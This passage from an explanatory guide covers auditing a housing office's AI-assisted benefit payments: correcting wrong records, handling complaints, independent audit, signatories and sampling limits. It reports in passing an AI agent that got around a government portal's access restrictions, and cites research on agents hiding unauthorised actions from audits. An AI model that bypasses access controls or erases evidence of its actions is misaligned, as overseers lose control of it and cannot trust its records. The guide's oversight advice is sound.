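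Restarting an agent from a saved state can also repeat a payment. Payment systems often prevent duplicates with a reference number that identifies a repeated request. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may write the request differently the second time, so a reference derived from its wording won't match. The housing office's payment software should create the reference from the case number and month, without using anything the agent writes.

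After a record is corrected, the decisions that people or software have already made from it still need correcting. A tenant whose income was recorded as too low for three months may have received £324 too much, and one whose payment left out the threshold may be owed £360. Officers should also look for reminder letters, repayment demands and reports to other agencies that used the wrong figure.

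The office should promptly tell affected tenants the old figure, the corrected one, the effect on their payments and how to object. Notification can be slow even in serious cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but nobody notified Services Australia until 10 September. With the same 12-week delay, the housing office would make about three more monthly payments based on a wrong record.

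### Complaints and appeals

Tenants can find errors that all the other checks missed, because they know what they earn. The office can help by printing the stored rent, the stored income and the calculation on every payment notice. A tenant who earns £1,400 would see at once that a stored income of £1,040 is wrong, even if she doesn't know the benefit rules.

A complaint also makes an error much more likely. If 10% of complaints are justified, the chance of an error is about ten times the threshold for a check. An officer should therefore open the source documents for every complaint. An agent asked to review its own record could repeat the mistake.

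The number of complaints is a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose 28 of the 56 remaining errors are underpayments and 28 are overpayments. Ten of the underpaid tenants might complain, while the overpaid tenants might not notice or might choose not to say so. Tenants who struggle with forms or fear losing their benefit may also stay silent. A month without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the records are right.

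The office should record the cause of each justified complaint and whether an officer had already approved the record. If officers have missed several errors of one kind, the office should plant errors of that kind in their next test.

An appeal may arrive years after a decision, so the office must keep a record of the inputs, model version, tools and policy used on the day of the decision. Help Net Security points out that a copy of the agent's final settings wouldn't be enough, because they describe only the agent's last day in use.

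### Who signs, and on what evidence

A named person should sign off on the monthly payment run and have the power to stop it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed audit protocol, requires "a named signatory, never an AI system". At the housing office, the signatory should not run the agent or be able to edit its records. Infosecurity Magazine also recommends a named owner for each agent. At the housing office, the owner could be responsible for fixing the problems that the signatory finds.

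The protocol grades how independent an audit is, using the example of an agent that matches orders, deliveries and invoices. An audit gets the lowest grade if the company's own auditors repeat the matching with a second agent that uses the same model family and the provider's logs. That is the same grade it would get if the first agent checked its own work. An audit gets a much higher grade if an outside firm does it with a different vendor's model, fixed matching software and protected logs. These grades come from reasoning about a constructed case and don't measure how many errors each arrangement would catch.

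The evidence should include records that the agent can't alter. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* reports that Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, in an October 2026 working paper, use a theoretical model to predict that more frequent audits will deter unauthorised actions only if the evidence survives an agent's attempts to hide those actions.

Before signing, the signatory needs to see the results as well as the list of approvals. Huang notes that a user might approve 47 separate operations without seeing their overall result. The results should include the total paid, the number of stopped payments and any unresolved differences in the reconciliation.

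Ghani recommends that reviewers of AI-written reports verify the inputs and sources by hand and check whether the figures make sense together. The summary of a report that EY Canada withdrew put the loyalty points market at more than $200 billion, with only 30% to 50% of it unused. Later pages put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. A reviewer who compared the two passages would have found the conflict without any outside data.

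If the sample of 475 contains no detected errors, the signatory can state that the office corrected 144 errors, that about 20 probably remain among the high-risk records, and that the rest contain fewer than 180. This supports an upper limit of roughly 200 wrong records remaining, although the true number in the example is 56. If the sample were 950 records, again with no detected errors, the limit would fall to about 110. Neither result would justify stating that every payment is right.

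Before it sees the results, the office should decide what would make the signatory refuse to sign. For example, if officers find three errors in the sample of 475, as many as 2.6% of those 18,000 records, or about 470, could be wrong. The signatory could then hold the affected group of payments if officers can identify a shared cause, and otherwise order a larger sample. Because a late payment can also harm a tenant, the office should have a way to pay last month's amount while officers investigate.
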